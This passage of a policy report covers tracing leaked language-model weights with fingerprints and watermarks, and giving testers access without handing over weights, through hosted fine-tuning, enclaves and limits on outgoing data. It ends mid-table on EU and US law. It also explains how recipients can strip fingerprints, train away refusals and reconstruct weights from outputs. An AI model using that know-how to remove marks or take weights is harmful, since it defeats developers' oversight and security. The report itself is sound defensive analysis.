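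## Tracing a leaked copy to its source

Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked LLaMA, and the sources of several other leaks are also unconfirmed. A developer that finds its weights online can check its records of who downloaded them. If it gave each recipient a slightly different copy, it can also check whose copy leaked.

### Download records

A developer can send each recipient a personal link or require an account, and log who downloaded which files and when. These records identify a leaker only if something ties the leaked files to one particular download. The LLaMA torrent included such a tie, a personal download link. In the interview he posted as shawwn, Presser expected that Meta could find the link just by searching its list.

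Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had put a "unique identifier code" in the model itself to catch leakers, and that the leaker had left it in, but the magazine was probably describing the same link. The engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's distribution found that they matched, which would be unlikely if Meta had altered the weights for each applicant.

Without the link, Meta would have had only a list of everyone who had downloaded the model before the leak. Such a list is useful when four research groups hold a model, as with GPT-2, but much less useful when a company has approved many applicants. Download records also identify only the account that downloaded the files. Colleagues may share an account, and an intruder may steal the files from a recipient who followed every rule.

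### Giving each copy an identifier

A fingerprint is a hidden mark in a copy of the weights. Researchers also use the word for tests that need no hidden mark, such as the one that linked miqu to Llama 2. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a newer such test, which gave similarity scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B it covered. A developer could use this kind of test to show that a suspect model came from its own. But every recipient's copy would give the same result, and *SEAL* (2025) notes that these tests can't tell a stolen copy from a legitimate one.

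To find the leaker, the developer has to put a different identifier in each copy. An identifier of k bits has 2^k possible values, so seven bits give 128 values, enough for 100 recipients. But with 100 of the 128 values in use, a single misread bit would usually turn one recipient's identifier into another's, and the developer would accuse the wrong recipient.

Extra bits guard against this. The developer could store each bit three times and use the majority value, which takes 21 bits. A Hamming code, a standard method of error correction, takes only 11, the original seven plus four check bits. Each check bit records whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit changes, the combination of failed checks shows which one.

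Correcting more errors takes more bits, but a large model has plenty of room for them. The method in *SEAL* stores up to 1,024 bits. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method that stores a user's identifier in a Reed–Solomon code, which can correct several errors at once.

### Marks in the weights

A developer can mark a copy by rearranging its weights without changing what the model does. Many of a language model's layers multiply their input by one matrix, apply a simple function to the results, and multiply those by a second matrix. If the developer shuffles the columns of the first matrix and the rows of the second in the same way, the output stays the same.

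*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses such shuffles to store an identifier. Each marked part of the model is shuffled into one of 256 preselected, numbered orders, so its order stores one byte (eight bits). The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 32 layers with two suitable parts each, so it can store 64 bytes.

To read the identifier, the developer applies all 256 orders to each part of the original model and checks which result is closest to the suspect model. It then looks for the recipient whose identifier best matches the recovered bytes. The developer needs the files of both models, and can't read the mark by chatting with the suspect model because the mark doesn't affect its replies.

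The mark survives ordinary changes to the weights well. After quantisation to 3 bits, a full reading recovered every byte of the mark. A faster reading of part of each matrix recovered 72%, far more than the developer would need to identify a recipient. Fine-tuning did not damage the mark in the one fine-tuned model the team tested. Marking a 70-billion-parameter model took 37 seconds.

A recipient who knows the method can defeat the tracing by rearranging the weights again, without reducing the model's quality. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the developer would then know that the copy was unauthorised, but not who had leaked it.

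Another way to mark a copy is to change some of its weights slightly. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this in the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. Each user has a secret key. The developer picks 50 rows of the table and adjusts them so that a calculation involving that key and other weights gives a result close to zero. To read the mark, the developer needs the suspect files and the original, and repeats the calculation with every user's key and with random keys. The leaker's key should give unusually small results in many of the 50 rows.

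The team still detected the mark every time after quantisation from 16 bits to 8 or 4, except in one test, on a 2-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, where detection fell to 84%.

For fine-tuned models, the team calculated the error rates by assuming, based on their tests, that the right key would rank in the best 20% for about 40 of the 50 rows. A wrong key would do so for about 10, so they required at least 30 for a match. On these figures, the developer would recognise the right user 99.96% of the time, and the chance of a false match among 100,000 users would be 0.007%. The team didn't make 100,000 copies to check this. They also treated the rows as independent, so the real error rates could be higher if fine-tuning tends to damage many rows together.

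### Trained responses to secret inputs

A developer can also train a model to give a particular answer to a secret question. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use short English phrases as the questions. For each phrase, they rank the possible next words by the probability the model assigns them, skip the top words that make up the first 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three. They then fine-tune the model to give that word as its answer.

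The answers are plausible but unusual, with an average probability of 1.4% in the original model. An unmarked model might give a few of them by chance, but not hundreds. With only a chat window, the developer can ask a suspect model the questions and count the expected answers.

The team added 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without much loss of quality. A developer may need many pairs because each one it discloses to prove its case could stop working, since other people who run leaked copies can then block that question.

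*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a method that combines secret inputs with changes to the weights. It works on models that, like gpt-oss, send each piece of text to a few of many experts. Each recipient's identifier has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, which allows about 4.3 billion identifiers. The developer trains one small weight change for each symbol in each position, 64 in all. The developer can then make each recipient's copy by adding the 16 changes for that recipient's identifier, without further training.

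Each position has its own secret trigger, such as a rare string of punctuation. When a prompt begins with the trigger, the weight change steers the model towards a particular expert, which reveals the symbol. A developer with the suspect files can either watch which experts the model uses or compare the weights with the original to see which of the 64 changes are present. Both methods identified every copy in tests with up to 10,000 recipients.

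When the developer has only chat access to the suspect model and can't see its experts, it builds candidate copies with different identifiers and checks which copy best predicts the suspect's replies. This method recovered the complete identifier in 234 of 240 tests, using 128 prompts per copy.

The mark slightly changes the model, which is a drawback for safety testing. The marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, so a tester with that copy would underestimate the original model's programming ability. Rearranging the weights avoids this problem almost entirely, so it suits testers better if the developer trusts them not to remove the mark.

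### What survives ordinary use

People who get hold of a model often quantise it, fine-tune it or merge its weights with those of another model of the same design. In doing so, they may damage the fingerprint without knowing it is there.

Quantisation does little harm to most recent fingerprints. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the developer could still read the identifier from the weights after quantisation to 3 bits. Reading it through a chat window was less reliable, but at least 84% of the identifier's positions were correct at 4 bits. *FPEdit* (2025) and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also report that their fingerprints survived quantisation.

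Fine-tuning does more damage to trained responses. Nasery and colleagues marked models by inserting pairs of prompts and responses, then fine-tuned them on a standard set of instructions. 77% of the pairs survived when a model had 1,024 of them, and just over 60% survived when it had 8,192. Without the measures that protect the model's quality, 97% of the smaller set would have survived, but the model's average benchmark score would have fallen from 61.1 to 58.0.

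Results for the same method can vary widely between studies. Instructional Fingerprinting, an older technique, kept all its marks after fine-tuning in *DNF* (2026), but *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of it unreliable. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), fine-tuning on French conversations removed all the marks from two small models and left 40% in a larger one. The studies used different models and training data, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Each study also proposes a new method and reports good results for it, so independent tests would be more convincing.

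Papers also disagree about how well these marks survive merging with another model. *DNF* reports that Instructional Fingerprinting held up well, while *KinGuard* reports that merging quickly erased it. In *FPEdit*'s comparison, one method kept all its marks however much of the other model was mixed in, but it used garbled text that is easy to notice, and it made the model worse.

These tests mostly cover routine changes, not determined attempts to remove a mark. Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning aimed at their mark and could still read it, but the training lasted only 300 short steps. *EverTracer* (2025), which looks for memorised text in a model's output probabilities, notes that nobody had systematically studied deliberate attempts to erase what a model has memorised.

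### When recipients compare copies

Recipients can work together to hide who leaked a model, for instance by averaging their copies' weights, which weakens each copy's mark. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that ordinary fingerprints identified a single leaker about as well as its own method did, but failed when several recipients combined their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the combined model may not reliably match any one recipient's copy. Its method marks copies so that combining them produces a model that works badly.

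Recipients can also ask several copies the same question and avoid any answer that differs between them. If no two copies share a secret question, this hides all the fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each secret question to a random selection of copies, so that the copies held by any small group of recipients will share some of them.

One test simulated 2,048 copies and put each question in about 24% of them. With 2,048 questions, three colluding recipients would have about 29 in common. Their copies all give the same answers to these 29, so the colluders can't find them by comparing copies. An innocent recipient's copy would contain only about seven of the 29, which lets the developer tell the colluders apart from innocent recipients. With more than 2,048 questions, the developer almost always identified at least one of the three.

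The number of questions needed to guarantee this rises steeply with the size of the group. By their formula, four colluders require about 25 times as many questions as three. They think larger groups are unlikely because running several models for every request is expensive. However, recipients who average their weights get a single model that costs no more to run than the original.

Liu and colleagues tested averaging with groups of up to 100, and they had the suspect files. The table shows the largest group in which they always identified at least one member.

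| Weight changes the developer prepared | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 3 | None |
| 64 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 128 | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 192 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

Tracing gets harder with more recipients, because different groups of them are more likely to produce the same average. A developer that shares a model with a dozen testers can trace a leak much more easily than one that licenses it to thousands of customers.

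### Mistral's mark on miqu

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the leaked miqu files were watermarked, but little else is publicly known about the watermark. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported his statement without explaining where the watermark was or how Mistral could read it. It may have been in the weights or in the model's answers to secret questions.

It is also unclear whether each customer's copy had a different mark. A mark shared by all the copies would have let Mistral recognise its own model but not identify the customer. Mensch knew that a customer's employee had leaked the model, so either the mark was specific to that customer or Mistral had other evidence, such as download records or an admission. He also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the company probably couldn't have found the source just by checking a short list of recipients.

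### What a trace achieves

Tracing can't recover a leaked model. Meta could disable the link from the LLaMA torrent, but it couldn't delete the copies that Presser and others had already downloaded. A developer also needs a suspect copy to check for a fingerprint, so it has nothing to test if someone runs a leaked model privately and never shares it.

Deterrence is probably the best reason to mark copies. A company that knows a leaked copy can be traced to it has more reason to store the files securely and restrict which employees can reach them. For this to work, recipients must know that their copies are marked, but they don't need to know how. Marking does less to deter someone who applied under a false name, or an intruder who steals a recipient's copy and lets the recipient take the blame.

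LLaMA's personal links and miqu's watermark didn't prevent those leaks, but the LLaMA leaker apparently overlooked the link, and the employee who leaked miqu may not have known about the watermark. Leaks that a fingerprint deterred would leave no public record, so these two failures are weak evidence of how often deterrence works.

A match can also support a legal claim against the recipient, depending on the contract and the law. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) proposes gathering the evidence in two stages. The developer first queries the suspect model through its public service until at least one likely leaker can be named. The developer then uses that result to request the model's weights, which could provide stronger evidence and identify anyone else involved.

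The recipient could reply that the match identifies the leaked copy but doesn't prove who leaked it. The developer can usually recreate any recipient's copy, so its own staff could have leaked an identical one. The developer's case would be stronger if its download records pointed to the same recipient and an independent party had held the secret keys since before the leak.

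## Giving deep access without handing over a copy

A developer can't recover a leaked copy by tracing it, so it may prefer not to hand one over. Testers can instead fine-tune the model remotely, send programs to run on the developer's servers, or work in a supervised room on its premises. The developer can also use processors that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs.

### Hosted fine-tuning

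Customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker service can fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. They supply the training examples, the program that repeats the training steps, and the loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. Thinking Machines places this access between an ordinary API and open weights. Customers can do more harm with it than with an API that only answers questions, but the company can monitor use, keep its guardrails in place and revoke access.

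A tester could use such a fine-tuning service to train away a model's refusals, or to check whether the model is hiding an ability. The service would have to accept harmful training examples, which a provider may normally block. Charnock and colleagues therefore list "unfiltered" fine-tuning as a separate kind of access.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't let a tester study the model's internals, and Thinking Machines treats white-box access for vetted safety researchers as a separate stage. It says researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. For example, they found that removing a single pattern from a model's activations can stop it refusing. A tester with only hosted fine-tuning could discover that refusals are easy to remove but couldn't find out why.

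For a developer that already sells fine-tuning, admitting a tester costs little beyond the computing. Other developers would have to build the service first.

The weights stay with the host, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the scores a model gives to possible next tokens can reveal details of its design. Suppose a model calculates scores for 100,000 tokens from 8,192 activations in its last layer. If a tester collects many complete lists of scores, at most 8,192 of them can be independent, because the rest are combinations of those. By collecting 10,000 lists and counting the independent ones, the tester could learn how many activations the layer has. That number may be a trade secret, but knowing it is very far from having a copy of the model.

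### Running testers' programs

A research interface lets testers write their own programs and run them on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe a version called a flexible query API, in which the tester gets full access to a mock model and mock data. The tester writes and debugs a program on these, then submits it to run on the real model. In principle, this allows any test that direct access to the model would allow.

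Testers can use a mock model to check that a program runs, but not to learn what results it will produce on the real model. A tester who sees something odd in those results will want to change the program and run it again, which may require another review.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial that gives some idea of the delay. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. They used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. With everyone on a call, preparing, approving and running the test and returning the result took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. At this rate, ten rounds would take more than four and a half hours, and reviewing a program that handles real secrets would probably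 take longer.

The developer also has to check what each program sends back, because some results could let a tester reconstruct the weights. For example, if a layer has 8,192 inputs, seeing what goes in and what comes out for 8,192 independent examples gives enough equations to solve for all its weights. But Casper and colleagues think sharing a small part of the weights would be unlikely to cause significant security risks. A ban on exporting weights would therefore block some safe requests and allow some dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for the developer to object to a particular request and have the dispute settled.

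Such an interface takes staff time to build and supervise. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access only to what a test requires, and logs of what each tester does. They warn that the employees who know how to set up these protections may not have time. Appointing one person to deal with the testers could reduce the burden.

### Limits on outgoing data

To steal a full set of weights, a tester has to get roughly as much information out of the building as the weights contain, whether by copying the files or reconstructing them from results. A host can therefore make theft much slower by limiting outgoing data.

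A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits, at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it at 10 megabits per second takes 18.5 days. A thief who can run programs on the host may be able to quantise the model first, so the table also gives times for a version at 4.5 bits per parameter.

| Outgoing rate | 2 TB at 16 bits | 563 GB at 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.3 hours |
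| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 5.2 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 52 days |
| 1 GB per day | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |

A limit of 10 megabits per second wouldn't protect the model during a four-week test. With a limit of 1 GB per day, a thief could take only 28 GB in that time, or about 5% of the quantised files.

One gigabyte is plenty for ordinary answers, since a 1,000-word reply takes up about 6 kilobytes, but the activations from a single conversation can exceed it. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer for each token produces about 1.3 GB of them over 1,000 tokens at 16 bits. A tester would have to analyse them on the host's machines and export only the findings, such as how accurately a classifier could detect deception.

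The limit has to apply to all of a tester's accounts combined, or someone could split the files across accounts. The limit also does little to prevent imitation, because a rival can train its own model on the replies without obtaining the weights.

### Supervised rooms

A developer can also invite testers to its premises and give them unrestricted white-box access there. Casper and colleagues expect this to be more flexible and efficient than an API. Testers can examine anything in the model, including its weights, and change their experiments without waiting for someone to approve each program.

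Some tests remain difficult to run in the developer's building. A government institute may not want to bring classified questions there, and a team that relies on its own computers may not be able to move them. Testers who have only a week can hardly spare the time to travel. The developer also has to provide a room, machines and people to supervise the visitors.

Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. This shows that on-site inspection can work on a large scale, but those inspectors work under international agreements, while AI testers often depend on the developer's consent.

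A limit on network traffic doesn't help if a visitor can copy the files onto a drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB. The room's machines therefore need to block unapproved storage devices. Charnock and colleagues also mention screening visitors, escorting them and banning wireless connections from outside devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing especially sensitive information to only part of the testing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

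### Are testers as safe as employees?

Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could bring the risk of a leak close to that posed by the developer's own employees. They base this partly on financial auditing, where auditors see confidential information under rules on training, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They also say employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they doubt that, without legal support, a developer could give visiting testers as much reason to follow the rules as its employees have.

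The claim is plausible for hosted access and may even be too cautious. A tester who can only submit approved programs and export 1 GB a day has less opportunity to take the weights than an engineer who maintains the servers. The claim is harder to defend for a supervised room with unrestricted access, because the developer relies more on searches and on the visitor's honesty. An employee who leaks a model may lose a salary and valuable shares. A testing organisation may lose its reputation and future clients, but an individual tester may have less at stake.

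Testers also increase the number of people who could leak a model. Adding ten equally trustworthy testers raises the risk of a leak by about 5% if 200 employees already have access to the weights, but doubles it if only ten do. Outside access therefore increases the risk by a larger proportion at a company that has restricted its own staff's access.

Know-how is harder to contain than files. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who tests models for several companies could pass on technical knowledge without meaning to. Nobody has published leak rates that would show whether testers leak more than employees. Employees are an imperfect standard, since Microsoft's own researchers released WizardLM-2 too early.

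### What testers give up

Testers who work on the developer's machines may reveal their questions and methods to the company they are examining. The questions could then end up in the next model's training data, even by accident.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to record a tester's questions, but the tester usually can't check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly weak at protecting testers' privacy. Giving testers a copy of the weights would solve this problem, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received an unprotected copy of a leading closed model for this purpose.

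Brundage and colleagues note that developers have considerable control over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. A developer that hosts the model can also reject a program or limit how many requests a tester makes. Even without bad faith, an interface failure lasting one day of a five-day test would take away a fifth of the tester's time.

Finally, testers have to trust that the interface gives them the right version of the model. Charnock and colleagues want testers to keep access to the same version after the developer updates the model, so that others can reproduce the results.

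The developer of an open-weight model could make it easier to check whether the released version is the one testers used by giving them a hash of the files they are testing. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. After the release, anyone could calculate the hash of the published files and compare the two. A mismatch wouldn't show how much the model had changed. Testers working through an interface also couldn't be sure, even if the hashes matched, that it had really used those files. Still, the check takes almost no effort, and testers who held a copy could use it too.

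### Encrypted processors

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is using it. The program runs in an enclave, an environment whose contents the machine's owner can't read. If the developer puts its weights into an enclave and the tester adds the questions, neither has to show its data to the other.

Trask and colleagues explain how the developer and the tester can trust the enclave. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip for signing messages, and publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signatures. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt its memory. It also calculates a hash of each layer of software and signs a report containing the hashes. In a check called attestation, the developer and the tester each verify the signature, confirm that the report is new, and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed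 to use.

The developer then sends the weights over an encrypted connection, and the tester sends the questions. The enclave runs only programs that both have approved, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

The programs may contain secrets too. Each side can hide parts of its program if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

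On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials of this method with real secrets on both sides. Previously, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the testers had to reveal their questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. The trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, had kept these questions in reserve and never given them to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

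OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined supplied the software, and the other published accounts also come from organisations that took part, so an independent review would be useful.

The trials protected the testers' questions, but they were black-box tests. Trask and colleagues don't report any fine-tuning or reading of activations. In principle, the enclave could run programs that do both, if the developer approved them and their output didn't reveal too much about the weights.

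The testers also had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. The protection depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it. Here, the model's developer and the cloud company were both part of Google, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Gemini also relied on private functions that AVERI could not inspect or put on an approved list. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted the arrangement.

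This was still much better than an ordinary API, which would have given Google the questions as plain text. A future test could use another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial used Microsoft's.

Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% for the loss of computing speed. They think legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. Model size is another obstacle. Their trial used a single H100 processor with 80 GB of memory, but the weights of a 2 TB model would fill at least 25 of them. The connections between the processors would also need protection, and the team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model. Researchers have also found flaws in earlier enclaves, so a developer shouldn't assume encryption makes a leak impossible.

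Enclaves could also help testers confirm which version of a model they are examining. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Users can check that the enclave follows this policy. For a safety test, the record would have to include a hash of the weights, because a hash of the software alone doesn't show which model the software loaded.

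### Misuse of hosted access

Keeping the weights on the developer's machines doesn't stop people from misusing the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious tester who uses a version with reduced safeguards to help with a cyberattack. The developer can look for signs of this and close the tester's account.

Protecting testers' secrets makes this harder. If the enclave hides all the questions and answers from the developer, it also hides requests for help with an attack. The developer could still require the tester to use an approved program and a fixed set of questions, perhaps checked first by an independent party. That would suit a standard benchmark better than open-ended attempts to defeat the safeguards.

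In April 2026, a small group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because it was skilled at finding software weaknesses. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity went beyond those systems. It did not publicly confirm the rest of the story.

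The users belonged to a private online forum and reportedly gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that they guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

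Despite the word "leaked" in the article's title, neither report mentions anyone copying the weights. The group used a hosted model without authorisation, and Anthropic could end that by closing the route they had used. But a developer has to notice misuse before it can cut it off, and the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, two weeks after the model's announcement.

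David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to the model, so unauthorised access "was bound to happen". He also claimed that China must already have breached it, but offered no evidence beyond how easily this group got in.

Closing an account also doesn't erase what its users have already learned. If they had asked the model to find weaknesses in widely used software, they would still have had the answers after Anthropic shut them out, and the software's makers would have had to fix the flaws before someone exploited them.

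## What laws and contracts require

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a developer to give outside testers an unreleased model's weights. The European Union goes furthest on access and has the most detailed rules on keeping unreleased weights secure. Developers that sign its code of practice agree to bring in outside evaluators, and its regulator can demand access to the weights for its own tests. After a leak, a developer has to rely mainly on contracts and on older trade secret and copyright laws, which can work against whoever leaked the files but do little about strangers who already have copies.

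### Outside evaluators in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

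Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act requires adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail, but it lets the developer's own staff do it. The commitment to use outsiders comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta did not. A company that hasn't signed must still satisfy the Act, but it can do so another way.

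Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before it goes on the market, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if they show, with benchmark scores and other evidence, that the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. They can also skip them if they look early for evaluators and find none who qualify, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

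The evaluators should get "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw output scores and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The list doesn't include a copy of the weights, and a developer could provide everything on it through hosted white-box access. The words "as appropriate" also allow for much less access. A developer could argue that a question-and-answer test needs only an API, and the code directs it to consider the security risks of deeper access.

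Open-weight models that pose systemic risk are not exempt from these duties. The code treats the weights differently only after release, when signatories must continue to give some outside evaluators free access. They can do this through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. Publishing gives evaluators the ordinary version, but the code also calls for access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which a developer may never publish.

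The timing of the paperwork suits closed models better. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the day the model goes on the market. The full report may come up to 15 working days late if the office receives an interim version and accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith. The release doesn't need the office's approval. If the office finds a serious problem in the full report, it can still press the developer to withdraw a closed model, but people may already have been downloading an open-weight model's files for three weeks.

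Under the code, if a signatory deliberately changes a model that is already on the market, for example by training it further, and the change undermines its earlier risk assessment, it must update the assessment before offering the new version. A developer that keeps training a systemic-risk model after a preview, as Mistral did with Large 4, therefore can't assume that the preview's test results still apply.

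### When the regulator can demand the weights

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

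Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents don't settle the matter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lists what the Commission can request, including the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system while it is running. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have.

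This power belongs to the regulator and the experts it appoints, so it doesn't help an academic or a testing company that wants access on its own behalf. The regulation doesn't settle whether the files would leave the developer's premises, since each decision must specify how the provider is to give access. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss those who don't.

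The Commission may order a provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This solves the privacy problem that testers have with most hosted access. But the same logs could show who copied a file, so switching them off may make a leak harder to trace.

In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the law. For an open-weight model, this would help only if the Commission acted before the weights were published. That may be difficult with its current staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, while the code's lead drafters wanted the AI safety unit to have 100.

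The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th and reports that one set dealt with security and independent outside evaluations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th, which is probably the better date because his firm represents AI companies in the EU. The requests show that the office is interested in outside testing, but asking companies about their practices is much less than testing a model directly.

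### Voluntary agreements and American state laws

The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, rely on voluntary agreements for access to models. Neither can force a company to provide a model, and the agreements don't give them a general right to the weights. A developer that dislikes an institute's terms can offer less access or none, though this may damage its relations with the government.

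California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum amount of outside testing, so a company can comply with only modest testing if it describes that testing accurately.

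The law applies to both open-weight and closed models. A developer counts as deploying a model when it gives the model to a customer for ordinary use, even if the public can't get it, but not when it gives the model to somebody mainly to evaluate it. A developer that sent a sufficiently large model to a few customers, as Mistral did with miqu, would therefore have to publish the required information about it. It would not have to if it sent the files only to a safety tester.

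Illinois has taken up independent audits in SB 315. A duty to undergo an audit doesn't by itself require a developer to hand over a copy of a model's weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance records, interview staff and check a company's claims about its security, as well as study the model where necessary. Much of this requires no contact with the weights, and auditors who do look inside a model can work on the developer's machines.

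### Security before release

The EU code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The protection should at least withstand insiders and a group of about ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack.

Several of the measures affect early access. A signatory must keep a register of every device and location where the weights are stored, and set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. It must run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights. It may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

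The code doesn't ban giving a tester a copy, but the developer would have to account for the tester's machines and protect the files there to the same standard, which could be harder than hosting the test. A university group that downloads the weights to a shared computer would probably not meet that standard. The same problem arises with launch partners, who may need the files on many machines.

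The security commitment has a large exemption for models that are less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense if a leak would add little to what the public already has. But the code doesn't explain how to compare two models when, for instance, one is weaker overall but better at hacking. The AI Act's own cybersecurity duty has no such exemption, so a developer using the code's exemption would still need some protection for its model.

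The commitment requires developers to protect the weights until they are "made publicly available for download". Read literally, that wording would end the duty if a leak made the weights available without the developer's consent. A developer would be unwise to rely on that reading while any versions remain private.

California takes a lighter approach, letting large developers choose their own security measures. They must publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, and must then follow it. The final, amended version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary.

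### Would the LLaMA and miqu leaks have been reported?

The EU's rules for models above a training-compute threshold probably wouldn't have covered LLaMA or miqu, even if they had been in force, because both models were too small. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, or one-eighteenth of the threshold. Llama 2 70B, which Mistral used as the starting point for miqu, took about 8.4 × 10²³. To reach the threshold, Mistral would have had to train it on another 22 trillion tokens, eleven times the original amount. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, so a model below the threshold could still be covered.

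| Rules | Models covered | Leaks that must be reported | Deadline for first report | LLaMA and miqu |
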